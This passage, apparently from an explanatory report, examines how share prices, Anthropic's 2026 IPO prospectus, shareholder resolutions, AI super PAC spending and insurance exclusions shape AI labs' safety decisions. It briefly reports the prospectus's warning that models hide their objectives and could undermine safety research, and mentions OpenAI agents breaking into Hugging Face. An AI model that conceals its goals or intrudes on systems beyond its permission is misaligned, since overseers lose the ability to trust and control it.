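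Employees' reactions are harder to predict. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them all and, according to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had the rights to continue OpenAI's work. Anthropic's employees could easily find jobs, but Amazon and Google may not have similar rights to Claude. Without them, employees who left together would have to start again on a new model, so their threat would be less effective. A three-month delay would also give them a weaker reason to leave than the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

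The companies differ most when only a few directors want to delay a launch. At OpenAI, those directors could still block it if they controlled the Foundation's safety committee and were willing to use its veto against their colleagues. At Anthropic, they would be outvoted. The trust could then remove any directors it had appointed who voted to launch, but the model might already be on sale by the time it chose replacements.

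## How do share prices and stock listings affect safety decisions?

Shareholders who can't outvote a company's founders can still sell their shares. Once the shares trade on an exchange, executives see within minutes how investors have reacted to news of a delay or an accident. Most executives own enough shares that a change in the price noticeably affects their wealth.

### What a price reaction measures

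A share is worth what investors expect to earn from it, so when news moves the price, the change reflects expected profit and leaves out any harm that the company will never pay for. In the earlier launch example, three more months of testing cost the company $2 billion and spared society an expected $5 billion of harm. Announcing that delay would probably lower the share price, even though waiting was better for society.

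Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the news. Economists deal with this through event studies, which subtract the part of a share's move that would be expected from the wider market's move. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market falls 2% on a day when the share falls 5%. The market accounts for 3 points of the fall. The other 2 points, called the abnormal return, may be due to the news.

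An ordinary safety delay affects share prices too little to detect this way, and for now the method can only measure reactions to much bigger news. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth $1.27 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, so a delay that reduced the company's value by $2 billion would lower the price by 0.16%, or about 15 cents. On that first day, the price ranged from $92.72 to $115.10, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Averaging over many delays reduces the noise, but if shares typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a study would need about 625 delays to distinguish an average effect of 0.16% from zero. Labs have announced perhaps a dozen, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic before either had listed shares.

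### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on a Saturday, when the exchanges were closed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and on Monday 14 September investors sold AI shares around the world.

Three reports give different share-price figures. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) used Reuters figures from early trading. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported prices from that morning in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* gave price changes for the day but did not label them as closing prices.

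| Company | Early trading (The Straits Times) | Morning (Roytburg) | Day (Los Angeles Times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, chips | −3.5% | More than −3% | −3%, to $210.96 |
| AMD, chips | −5.6% | −5% to −6% | −4% |
| Intel, chips | Not given | −5% to −6% | −6% |
| SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI | As much as −13.2% | Not given | −11% |
| Alphabet | Not given | Almost +2% | Not given |
| Microsoft | Not given | +1.6% | Not given |
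| Meta | More than −1.4% | About +1.4% | Not given |
| Amazon | More than −1.4% | About −1.6% | Not given |

The Philadelphia index of chip companies fell about 6% while the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell 1.7%. Even if chip shares usually move twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, the wider market's fall would explain only 3.4 points of the drop. The true effect on chipmakers could be larger than the remaining 2.6 points or so, because the Nasdaq 100 includes several chipmakers, and their losses helped pull it down.

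Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the big cloud companies might gain from a slowdown. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build data centres to keep up with demand for better models. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already have. Nvidia can't do this, because its revenue comes from that spending. This weakens the earlier argument that a fund holding every AI company would lose from a slower pace. The fund would lose on its shares in chipmakers but could recover some of that loss on its shares in the cloud companies.

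Dan Ives, another analyst, suggested that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. He and Luria could both be right about the share prices, but shareholders would want different things depending on whose explanation applies. Luria's implies that Alphabet's shareholders gain if everyone slows down, including Google's own lab, while Ives's implies that Meta's shareholders gain if its rivals slow down and Meta doesn't.

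Other news also hurt shares that day. Oil passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $61 today at 5% interest but only $56 at 6%. Rising rates could explain some of the general fall in AI shares, but not why Alphabet and Microsoft rose while chipmakers fell. This difference is better evidence that investors reacted to Amodei's essay than the size of the sell-off is.

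Investors also had a reason to sell SoftBank shares in particular. Altman had said that OpenAI would not hold an IPO in 2026, which postponed SoftBank's chance to sell its OpenAI shares on an exchange. One day's price is not enough to tell how much of the 11% fall came from that and how much from the talk of a slowdown.

The share price moves also depend on how likely investors thought a slowdown was. Luria said the labs were not really slowing down until they announced a halt to training. Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery". If chipmakers' shares fell 3% because investors saw a 10% chance of a real slowdown, a slowdown that investors considered certain would lower them by about 30%.

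Amodei's essay lowered the share prices of Nvidia, AMD and Micron that Monday, but Anthropic had no listed shares that could fall. All three companies bought Anthropic shares two months later.

### Alphabet's fall after the Bard error

On 8 February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% after Reuters noticed that Bard had got a fact about a space telescope wrong in a promotional video. That took about $100 billion off the company's value. The wider market fell much less that day.

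The loss was far larger than any court award over a chatbot. The error hurt nobody, but it came a day after Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing. Investors were probably reacting to the risk that Google could lose its lead in search, rather than penalizing it for carelessness. If so, the fall gave Google a reason to hurry. Google released Bard the following month over its risk reviewers' objections.

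When reports in 2026 described Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro as late and weak at coding, Alphabet's shares fell about 4% in a day. Investors seem to have reacted to a product that looked less competitive. They could react the same way to a delay that makes a model safer but not more useful.

Safety incidents and lawsuits provide less evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI had no listed shares. The $6 million award against Meta and Google in the Los Angeles social media case is too small to have a visible effect on either company's share price. Investors would care about what it implied for the other claims. If Meta settled 10,000 of those for $1 billion in total, as in the earlier example, that would be 0.1% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion.

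### Anthropic's price and proceeds

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 gave investors a listed company that depends almost entirely on language models. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed earlier that month. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

News reports valued the company at anything from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion because they used different share counts and different prices. Shares outstanding are those that already exist. A fully diluted count adds the shares that would exist if holders turned all their options, convertible notes and similar rights into shares. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives both values at the close, and the share counts implied by those values can be used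 to estimate the values at the other two prices.

| Price | Value of shares outstanding | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| $83, offer | About $1.1 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50, opening | About $1.5 trillion | About $2 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

The initial sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees, and selling shareholders got the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares privately at the offer price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a unit of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven sell chips or computing capacity, or make parts for those who do, so they gain if Anthropic trains more and bigger models.

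Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day of trading, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The gain mostly shows that the banks set the price below what buyers would pay, since orders had come to about six times the shares available. It doesn't show what buyers thought about safety. But the prospectus had warned them that Anthropic's safety measures could slow its progress, and the warning didn't deter enough of them to stop the company from raising its price, though they might have paid even more without it.

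### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's S-1 went through many versions. On 1 June, the company submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings. A later draft reached investors and reporters in late September. The first public version followed on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. News reports often call all of these "the prospectus", although the wording could change between versions.

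| Document | Pages of risk factors | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, October filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX prospectus | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

The September and SpaceX counts come from Wang and Soni, who counted only the main body of each document. The October count comes from an Associated Press story carried by KSAT. Anthropic's risk section grew by about 13 pages between the two versions, but the rest of the document grew faster.

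Anthropic's sales help explain why its September draft stressed frequent, overlapping releases. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. The figure shows how quickly customers move to better models, and some could move to a rival's if Anthropic skipped a release. Many others would keep using the older model, so Anthropic would lose much less than 80% of its revenue.

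The September draft called the returns on safety work unclear but stated a belief that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. The October filing was blunter, warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. Neither version gives a figure for the loss.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company has a duty to balance profit with its public purpose, but gives no formula for doing so. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times and quotes the warning "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The columnist compared the Company Purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Google still paid a record privacy penalty eight years after its own IPO.

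In the October filing, Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out the more specific risk that a misaligned model could undermine Anthropic's safety research or the training of later models, since its models now do some of that research and write much of its code. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. According to The New Republic (2026), Anthropic concedes in the filing that it may discover some capabilities only after a model is on sale, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

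According to the filing, a serious accident at any leading lab could lead to public backlash and harsh regulation for all of them. A shareholder in Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to want OpenAI and Google to be careful, and an investor who owns shares in several labs has a stronger one.

Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Much of the press treated the warnings as extraordinary, but thezvi thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Risk factors are a poor guide to what executives believe, because a company has little to lose by adding a warning and can be sued for omitting one. The admission about measuring alignment is more informative than the general warning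 about extinction, because it is awkward for Anthropic to tell customers that its safety tests may become less reliable.

### Disclosure and lawsuits by investors

A private lab can describe its safety work in a blog post and leave out whatever it likes. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that for years Anthropic could warn about existential risk with little downside and even some benefit to its brand, whereas the risk factors in a prospectus carry legal liability.

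People who buy shares in a US offering can sue if the registration document misstates or omits a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If they sue over statements made after the offering, they generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

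Such suits could cost far more than suits by victims. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had misdescribed its safety tests and the share price fell to $73 when the truth came out. Buyers in the offering could claim the $10 difference from the offer price on up to 1.127 billion shares, for a total of $11.3 billion, almost 1,900 times the Los Angeles award. The total would be lower if some buyers had sold at a profit or if Anthropic could show that something else had caused part of the fall. Anthropic would pay out of its own funds, so its remaining shareholders would be compensating the buyers who sued.

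The risk of lawsuits gives a listed lab a strong reason to keep its safety promises, but also a reason to make vaguer ones. A lab that has promised only "appropriate" testing is much less likely to be sued successfully than one that promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for research and secretly waited seven. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noted that Anthropic listed its own candour as a risk, because plaintiffs could use its public statements about AI against it.

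Chakravorti's main objection is that a prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but leaves out the harm it could do to everyone else. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of workers' skills not at all. The problem follows from the definition of a material fact. In the earlier example of a model that helps swindlers, testing spared the victims $8 billion on average but saved the company only $0.4 billion, an amount that hardly warrants disclosure by a company worth $1.27 trillion. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm to others.

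Disclosure rules can still make companies publish facts that matter for safety. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, in five amendments to it and in the October filing. The 2 November amendment gave the total as $895.4 billion and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without fixed amounts. Anthropic's June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, so it needed newer figures to complete the sale after that date. Those contracts are the best public evidence of how much Anthropic's revenue needs to grow, and therefore of how costly a long delay could be.

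### Quarterly results, takeovers and pay

Listed US companies report results every quarter. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot, analysts could judge Anthropic "slow and too safe" and investors could be harsh on the next earnings call.

Investors were already watching Anthropic's growth closely before the listing. Its expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, while quarterly revenue growth dropped from 145% to 45%. Price cuts, competition from cheaper models and the general mood about AI also contributed to the lower valuation. Using prediction markets, thezvi estimated that the third-quarter revenue figure itself lowered the valuation by only about 4%, because people already knew the company had been struggling. Its profits have also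 been uneven. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the third-quarter loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

Quarterly reporting can make a delay seem more expensive than it is. Suppose a delay costs a company $2 billion in long-run value, but investors take the weak quarter as a sign of slower growth for years and lower the company's market value by $20 billion. An executive who cares only about long-run value counts the cost as $2 billion. One who gives today's share price a quarter of the weight counts it as $6.5 billion (0.75 × $2 billion + 0.25 × $20 billion). She can reduce the difference by explaining the delay, if investors believe her.

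At many listed companies, a low share price also makes a takeover or a campaign to replace the directors more likely, but Anthropic's share classes make both very difficult. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares, which can lower the price and make the shares less useful for raising money and paying staff.

Pay probably affects safety decisions at Anthropic more than takeovers do. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many own shares whose price they can now check every day. A listing also lets them sell once their lock-up periods end. An engineer who has sold most of her shares has less to lose by arguing against a launch than she did when all her wealth was in a private company. The conflict of interest is therefore worst in the months around the listing.

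The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds hold every company in a stock index, so they buy shares regardless of how careful a lab is and can't sell in protest at a delay.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion, including money from the banks' option to buy extra shares. Its risk section was less than half as long as Anthropic's. The difference doesn't show that SpaceX takes AI risks less seriously, because lawyers can describe a risk briefly and SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites.

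Shareholders notice a scandal in one business less when that business is a small part of the company. If xAI made up a tenth of SpaceX's value (a hypothetical figure) and a scandal like the one over Grok's images halved xAI's value, SpaceX's shares would fall by only 5%. The same scandal at Anthropic would halve its share price, because Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI. SpaceX's investors therefore put less pressure on xAI, whether to be cautious or to move quickly.

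OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. In September, Altman cited safety when he told Fortune that this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public. In the same interview, he said safety standards were not good enough to push AI capabilities much further. His explanation is plausible because a company that expects to pause its training again would have trouble promising growth to new shareholders.

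There were also commercial reasons to wait. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI planned to hold off until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic. AI shares were falling, and Burry thought the labs' warnings were meant to hide slowing growth. A company with purely financial motives might have made the same choice, though this doesn't prove that Altman's stated reason was false.

### More pressure to release, or less?

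Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace that September, but Altman put off OpenAI's listing while Amodei went ahead with Anthropic's. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time", though investors who had just paid $83 a share may disagree. The New Republic argues that investors paying for a company worth $1.5 trillion will demand growth, and that Anthropic will seek some of it from ordinary consumers, although the company states in its filing that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood".

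The listing also raised money that could cover the cost of a delay. Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees from the two share sales, enough to cover about 20 months of its compute and other commitments at the rate due over the next year. But it already held about $131 billion in June, so it could have afforded a delay of several months without going public. New capital would matter much more to a lab that was running out of cash.

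Amodei has said he hopes Anthropic will earn an investment-grade credit rating and use debt in future. Lenders get the same interest however well a launch goes, so they have less reason than shareholders to favour a risky one. But interest payments would add to Anthropic's bills while a launch was delayed.

For Anthropic, the pressure from listing probably comes less from shareholders' votes than from executives' and employees' concern about the share price. The company released two models ten days before trading began and announced its pretraining delay eleven days after trading began, so its first weeks don't show whether listing affects its safety decisions. The financial data firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares, as staff and early investors become free to sell in stages around the first earnings reports. A safety delay announced around one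 of those reports would hurt the people deciding on it more than the November delay did.

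## Do investors ever press for more safety?

Shareholders who think a company is taking too many risks with AI can sell their shares or propose a resolution for other shareholders to vote on at the annual meeting. Several groups have proposed such resolutions at the big technology companies since 2023.

In the United States, anyone who has held enough shares for long enough can send the company a proposal. The company prints the proposal, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it, in its proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on. A company can try to keep a proposal off the ballot, as Apple tried to do with one on AI and workers, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. Firms called proxy advisors recommend how to vote, and many funds follow their advice.

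Most shareholder resolutions are advisory. Under Delaware law, which governs Meta and many other large companies, the directors run the business, and shareholders generally can't order them to publish a report or postpone a product. Filers therefore word their proposals as requests, which the board may ignore even if shareholders approve them. Shareholders could respond by voting against the directors, but they can't vote them out if a founder controls most of the votes.

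### How a majority of outside shareholders lost at Meta

In 2024 the activist investment firm Arjuna Capital and two campaign groups, Open MIC and Ekō, filed nearly identical proposals at Meta and Alphabet. They wanted each company to report yearly on the risks from false information that people create or spread with generative AI. The report would cover risks to public welfare as well as to the company's finances, and measure whether the company's remedies worked. Chakravorti later asked Anthropic for something similar, a separate statement of AI's risks to the public.

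Meta urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, although Institutional Shareholder Services, an influential proxy advisor, recommended voting for it. The proposal got 16.7% of the votes cast for or against it, according to the official count in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024).

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them. They accounted for 3,448.1 million votes at the meeting. If all of those votes went against the proposal, it had much more support among the other shareholders than in the overall count.

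| Votes | For (millions) | Against (millions) | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 838.8 | 4,175.4 | 16.7% |
| Class B shares | 0 | 3,448.1 | 0% |
| All other shares | 838.8 | 727.3 | 53.6% |

The other shareholders favoured the report, but it lost by about five to one. Even if they had all voted yes, it would have received only 31%. The 53.6% is an estimate because Meta doesn't publish votes by share class. Open MIC reached the same figure, but its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 56.3%, which doesn't fit the official count.

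Shareholders have asked Meta to publish vote results by share class. In April 2026 the Illinois State Treasurer (2026) wrote to other shareholders in support of such a proposal. The proposal got 20.1% of the vote in May. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* estimates that it would have got 64.7% without Zuckerberg's shares, so his votes helped defeat it. Anthropic's founders, who hold a majority of ordinary votes, could defeat a resolution in the same way.

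### What shareholders asked for

The next table compares AI proposals at four companies. The Microsoft result comes from Fortune (2024) and the Apple result from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. For Alphabet, PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* gives the overall result, and Open MIC gives the result excluding insiders' shares. The 2026 percentages come from *Meta AGM Results* and match the votes in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026).

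| Meeting | Request | All votes | Without founders' extra-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and false information | 21% | Same |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on AI and workers | 37.5% | Same |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and false information | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI that targets advertising | 14.5% | 46% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and false information | 17.6% | 45.7% |
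| Meta, May 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

These proposals asked only for reports and assessments, though a report can embarrass a company into changing a product. None asked a company to delay a launch or pass a safety test before one. The chatbot assessment came closest, but it was about privacy.

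Outside shareholders at Meta supported the 2026 proposals for AI reports much less than the 2024 ones. They hadn't become more loyal to management in general. About 85% still wanted equal votes for all shares, compared with 84% in 2024, and support for publishing votes by share class rose from about 55% to 65%. They may have lost interest in AI reports, but the requests also differed. According to Boardroom Alpha, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, filed the 2026 proposal on data. Meta's board recommended a vote against that proposal, and some shareholders who wanted more oversight may have distrusted the group.

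Child safety shows a similar pattern. By the same arithmetic, about 59% of outside votes in 2024 backed a report on whether Meta was reducing harm to children. The report might not have covered chatbots, but outside shareholders were asking about child safety more than a year before the scandal over Meta's chatbot rules for minors. In 2026 only 11% supported tying executives' pay to improvements in child safety, perhaps because setting pay conditions interferes more with the board's work than requesting a report does.

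### What companies did afterwards

Shareholders seem to have gained more from negotiating than from voting. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Comcast and at least one other company agreed to disclose more about their use of AI after a labour group filed shareholder proposals. The group's similar campaign at Amazon was heading for a vote in 2024. Companies may prefer disclosing some information about their use of AI to explaining a large protest vote. But Comcast is mainly a cable and media company, so its agreement is weak evidence of what an AI developer would concede about its own models.

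Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report after the December 2023 vote. Open MIC and its partners said the report had encouraged them, but didn't claim that their campaign had caused it. They filed their proposal again in July 2024, so they evidently wanted more than the report gave them.

At Meta, a proposal on the board's governance guidelines also won most of the votes cast by outside shareholders in 2024. SHARE, which filed it with a Canadian church pension plan, said it would continue discussions with the board. Outside shareholders seem to have gotten little of what they wanted, since they were still asking for equal voting rights and separate vote counts on the company's 2026 ballot. No account of these campaigns describes a company testing a model longer, delaying it or withdrawing it because of a vote.

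### Pension funds and asset managers

If shareholders who own a bit of every company have reason to want caution, large funds should be among the strongest supporters of these resolutions. Open MIC names Norway's sovereign fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, as supporters of the Microsoft proposal.

Yet that proposal got only 21% of the vote, and founder control doesn't explain the defeat, because Microsoft has no founder with extra votes. Large institutions own most of Microsoft's shares, so many of them were almost certainly part of the 79% majority against it. Open MIC's list covers only supporters and doesn't show how the biggest index fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, voted.

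A fund can publish strict principles on AI and still vote against a proposal for a particular report without contradicting itself, because it may think the company already discloses enough or prefer to raise the matter privately. A test of its sincerity is whether it ever supports such a proposal when management objects. Norway's fund, the Comptroller's office and CalSTRS did so at Microsoft, but a single vote for a report is modest evidence that they would accept lower profits for more safety.

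### Conditions from private investors

Private investors leave less evidence than public shareholders, because any conditions they set would be in contracts that labs rarely publish. Some may have made funding conditional on a safety test, refused to invest because of safety concerns or supported a delay, but the accounts of funding rounds and pauses discussed earlier don't name any who did. For example, nothing reported about the milestones in Google's deal with Anthropic suggests that they include a safety test.

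Private investors have accepted limits that the labs wanted. OpenAI's early investors agreed to the profit cap, and Anthropic's accepted its trust. These were real concessions, but they show only that the investors wanted the shares enough to tolerate the limits.

An investor who wanted a stricter condition might also lack the bargaining power to get it. If a private round drew as much demand as Anthropic's IPO, a lab could turn away a fund that insisted on three extra months of testing and take the same money from another investor. Amazon and Google have more bargaining power because they supply Anthropic with computing, but that business gives them less reason to want a delay.

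### Spending on AI politics

There is much better evidence of what some funders want from governments. Super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, must report their spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

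The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national law that would override state laws. It had raised $125 million by September 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. About $100 million of that had ties to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, and $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, is also a director of Meta.

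Public First, the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of September, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that none of it went to elections, and that Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic's gift may still support campaigning indirectly if it pays for policy work that other donors would have funded, because those donors could then spend their money on campaigning.

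It's hard to identify every funder on either side. The Los Angeles Times reported that Public First had received millions from donors whose names aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the groups.

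Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through two of its own political groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, but Leading the Future's spending may still have frightened legislators elsewhere.

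Leading the Future then put most of its general election money into safe seats. Its largest bet in a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. By early November the group had just over $20 million left. In September Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

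### Why funders spend on rules

Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, says a national framework for AI would create American jobs and help the country compete with China. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that it supports protecting consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers." The group opposes a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

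The objection to a patchwork of state laws has some force, because a lab facing fifty slightly different state safety tests would spend money repeating work that made nobody safer. But a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one, so the objection doesn't support light regulation. A national law that overrode the states' rules and put little in their place would remove safeguards along with the duplication.

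Public First says it supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Anthropic backs the stricter state laws in New York and California. It would benefit commercially from rules that also bind its rivals, and large labs can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Its donations are therefore compatible with both sincere concern about safety and commercial interest.

Funders can gain from a change in the law even if the product stays the same. In our earlier launch example, a fully liable parent company with a 50% chance of having to pay for the harm saved an expected $2.5 billion by waiting, which was more than the $2 billion it gave up. Suppose a new law makes claims harder to win and lowers that chance to 30%. Waiting now saves the parent an expected $1.5 billion, so it launches. The model is as dangerous as before, but victims or taxpayers bear more of the cost.

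If launching carries a 5% risk of the $500 billion harm, such a law would cut the parent's expected payment from $12.5 billion to $7.5 billion, a saving of $5 billion. Spending $125 million on politics would pay for itself if it raised the chance of getting the law by 2.5 percentage points. To save the same $5 billion through testing under the old law, the company would have to lower the risk from 5% to 3%.

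These figures are invented. The 2026 campaigns were mainly about which government should write safety rules, not about damages for victims, but the two subjects overlap. State safety laws can impose fines and give a victim's lawyer a standard to cite when arguing that a company was careless. A federal law that overrode them could remove both the fines and the standard.

A weaker law would save money for every AI company, including those that gave nothing to the campaign for it. A single company therefore has reason to let others pay, while a venture firm with stakes in many AI companies would get more of the benefit. This may help explain why so much of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen Horowitz. An investor with similarly broad holdings who feared a disaster at one lab would have the same reason to fund a campaign for stronger laws.

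## Would insurance, liability rules or fines change the calculation?

A stronger liability law might persuade a company to delay a launch, just as a law that makes victims' claims harder to win might persuade it to launch early. In the earlier example, a start-up worth $100 billion gains $2 billion by launching now instead of testing for three more months. The testing would make a $500 billion harm one percentage point less likely, but with an even chance that the company escapes payment, the delay would save its shareholders only $0.5 billion.

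Each remedy changes a different part of that comparison. Better enforcement raises q, the chance that the company pays. Compulsory insurance makes it pay in advance for harm it could not afford to compensate afterwards. A fine can make an early launch expensive even if nothing goes wrong. A rule that makes every rival wait reduces what the start-up loses by waiting.

### What insurers have stopped covering

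Most companies' liability policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents they didn't consider when setting premiums. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered in this "silent" way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers began closing this gap in late 2025. By that November, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that under this wording, a plaintiff's allegation of AI use could be enough for the insurer to refuse to pay.

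A standard set of exclusions for generative AI followed in January 2026. The broadest of the three versions removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) from a company's general liability policy, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

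Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG said it had no current plans to do so, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions. Some insurers also sell cover for a model's errors, while others cover deepfakes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and concluded that the market was sorting AI risks by type instead of simply growing or shrinking.

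These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use models, not the labs that build them. A bank whose policy excludes its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to pay for a reliable chatbot, which raises the revenue from safety work (R), but it may instead decide not to buy a chatbot. The bank can't recover much of its loss from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims, and CSIS notes that other developers' terms are similar.

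### What OpenAI and Anthropic can claim

OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters (Dey, 2025). One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced.

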